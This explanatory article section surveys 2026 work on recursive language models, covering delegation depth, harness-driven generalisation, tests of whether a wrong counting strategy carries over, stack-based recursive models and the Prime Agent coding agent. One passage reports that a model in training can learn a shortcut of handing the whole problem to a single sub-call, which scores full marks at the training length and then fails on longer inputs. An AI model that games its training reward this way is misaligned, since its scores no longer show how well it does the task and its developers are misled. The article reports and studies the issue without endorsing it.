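These experiments used depth 1. When Harvey let the sub-models of the untrained Qwen root delegate further, the average score over 14 data rooms fell by 19 points, and four runs never produced a report. Harvey leaves open whether training for deeper delegation would change this. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents when to delegate and how to communicate with the agents they start. The paper reports that the trained agents could solve much harder tasks than those they had trained on.

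### Why a short task can prepare a model for a long one

Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, propose a general reason for these results. They think today's leading models are still poor at compositional generalisation, the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem by combining familiar ones. Developers compensate by training on ever more kinds of task and ever longer ones. Zhang and Khattab argue that a good harness, or scaffold, can partly compensate too, because it can turn a new problem into a series of calls that are "locally in-distribution", meaning that each resembles something in the training data.

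Suppose a model has learned to label 1,000 complaints in batches of 50 and is then given 32,000. For a plain model, the input would be far longer than any it had trained on. An RLM would only run its loop more times. Each sub-call would still receive 50 complaints, and the root model would still receive the input's length, a short sample and the output of its code.

The same reasoning applies to a new subject. If the file contains emails to sort into spam and ordinary mail, the root can write almost the same program with different instructions for the sub-calls. The root can treat the complaints and the emails as equivalent because the scaffold hides most of what distinguishes them. The sub-model still has to recognise spam, so this reasoning applies to the plan but not to the knowledge needed to carry it out.

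*Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) summarises experiments that trained RLMs on short inputs and tested them on inputs 8 to 32 times as long. The experiments also tested whether a strategy learned in one subject worked in another where tasks split up the same way. The trained RLMs succeeded at both. A newsletter by maeste adds that the plain model's test scores stayed flat while its training reward rose, and that an RLM using Qwen3-30B-A3B came close to or beat GPT-5.5. The flat scores are more informative than the comparison with GPT-5.5, because a small model trained on a particular kind of task can often match a larger general one, with or without an RLM.

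Ben Burtenshaw got a similar result in an independent reproduction, which Hurley describes. Burtenshaw trained Qwen3-4B on 32,000-token lists of general-knowledge questions, and the skill carried over to 256,000-token lists and to spam classification on 128,000 tokens of messages.

A model can also learn a shortcut that works only on short inputs, such as giving the whole problem to a single sub-call. This earns full marks at the training length, but on a longer input the sub-call overflows or suffers from context rot. *RLM Code*, shashikant86's account of an open-source toolkit for RLM experiments, says that a hint during training to break up the work can steer the model away from this shortcut. It adds that no scaffold can guarantee that calls will be familiar to the model, because that depends on the model's training data.

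### Can a bad habit carry over too?

If a scaffold makes different tasks look alike, a model might apply a method that suits only one of them. Hurley tested this with pairs of tasks on the same emails. In one task, the model had to count emails with a certain property, so adding the totals from each piece gave the right answer. In the other, it had to count distinct senders. If Alice and Bob appear in the first piece, and Alice, Bob and Carol in the second, adding the totals gives five senders instead of three.

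Hurley compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without a public set of add-on weights from RLM training. The weights raised its score on small OOLONG counting tasks from 0.219 to 0.469. In the main comparison, each version double-counted senders in 3 of 26 attempts.

The accuracy scores were less stable. Hurley measured how much more the training hurt the sender task than the email task. The difference was 8 percentage points in one set of runs and 46 in another that differed only in the random seed. The predicted error depends on the root treating the two tasks alike, which Hurley did not check. A harmful carry-over therefore remains possible, though Hurley found no sign of the specific mistake the test was designed to detect.

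### Recursive models with no Python session

Other work from 2026 uses almost the same name for a different design. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* studies models that make calls inside their own output, without a Python session. The model writes a token that opens a sub-problem, solves it in a fresh context, and writes another token that returns only the answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, which includes a proof about very long computations, also studies models that call one another in separate contexts.

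To calculate (3 + 4) × (2 + 5), for example, the model could open a context, or frame, that contains only 3 + 4. It writes 7 and returns, and the original frame continues with 7 × (2 + 5). The frames form a stack, and the model sees only the one on top. If **x**ₜ is everything written up to step *t* and *f* is the model's rule for choosing the next token, the two kinds of model differ as follows:

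- ordinary step-by-step reasoning: next token = *f*(**x**ₜ)
- recursive model: next token = *f*(Π(**x**ₜ))

Here Π removes everything except the active frame.

The experiments in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* use nested expressions of this kind. Models that reasoned in one continuous text did well on new examples similar to their training data, but their accuracy fell sharply when the reasoning became longer or more deeply nested. They had often learned to rely on cues elsewhere in the text that happened to work during training. The recursive models' accuracy fell much less because they could not see those cues.

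This supports Zhang and Khattab's argument in a simple setting where the researchers controlled what the model could see. But it provides little evidence about reading long documents. A recursive model has no variable for storing a 10-million-token input, and it has to write out each call itself.

### Prime Agent

In August 2026, Prime Intellect released an open-source coding agent based partly on the RLM, which Karten, Zhang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prime Agent*. The agent's only tool is a persistent Python session, where code can start several copies of Prime Agent at once as sub-agents. The software compacts the main context window when it gets too full, but the complete history stays on disk, where the agent can look it up with code. A second component, Continual Harness, lets the agent rewrite its own prompts, skills and stored notes as it works.

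Prime Agent works with existing models, though its developers expect larger gains from future models trained to use it. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. That score is above the reported baseline for human experts, and it shows that an agent built around an RLM can do very well on long sequences of actions. The long input in these games is the growing record of the agent's own moves rather than a document, so the benchmark doesn't test how accurately the agent would count complaints in a 10-million-token file. The score also doesn't separate the contribution of Opus 5 from that of the agent's ability to rewrite its instructions.

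Harvey's data rooms test recent models on long documents more directly. Without special training, seven models met an average of 23.3% of the criteria with ordinary tools and 62.4% as the root of an RLM. Claude Code, also running on Opus 5, met 24.6%. It stopped reading early and never started a sub-agent, although it could have. But the company gave Claude Code minimal instructions and had built the RLM scaffold specifically for this work, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap.
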